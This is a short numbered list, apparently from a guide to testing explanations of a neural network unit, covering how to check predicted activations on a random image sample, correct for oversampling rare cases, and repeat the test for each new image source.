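5. Predict the activations for a fresh random sample from the source you care about. Report the correlation, and compare the average error with that of a constant guess. With 10,000 images you may state the average error on that source to within 0.014, whatever the unit's function.

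6. Collect extra images in which the concept is present or the activation is high, and correct for having oversampled them. This supports claims about rare cases, with a margin that depends on how many such images you have.

7. Repeat the random test for every new source of images. Until you have done so, the conclusion from the fifth check applies only to the source you sampled.
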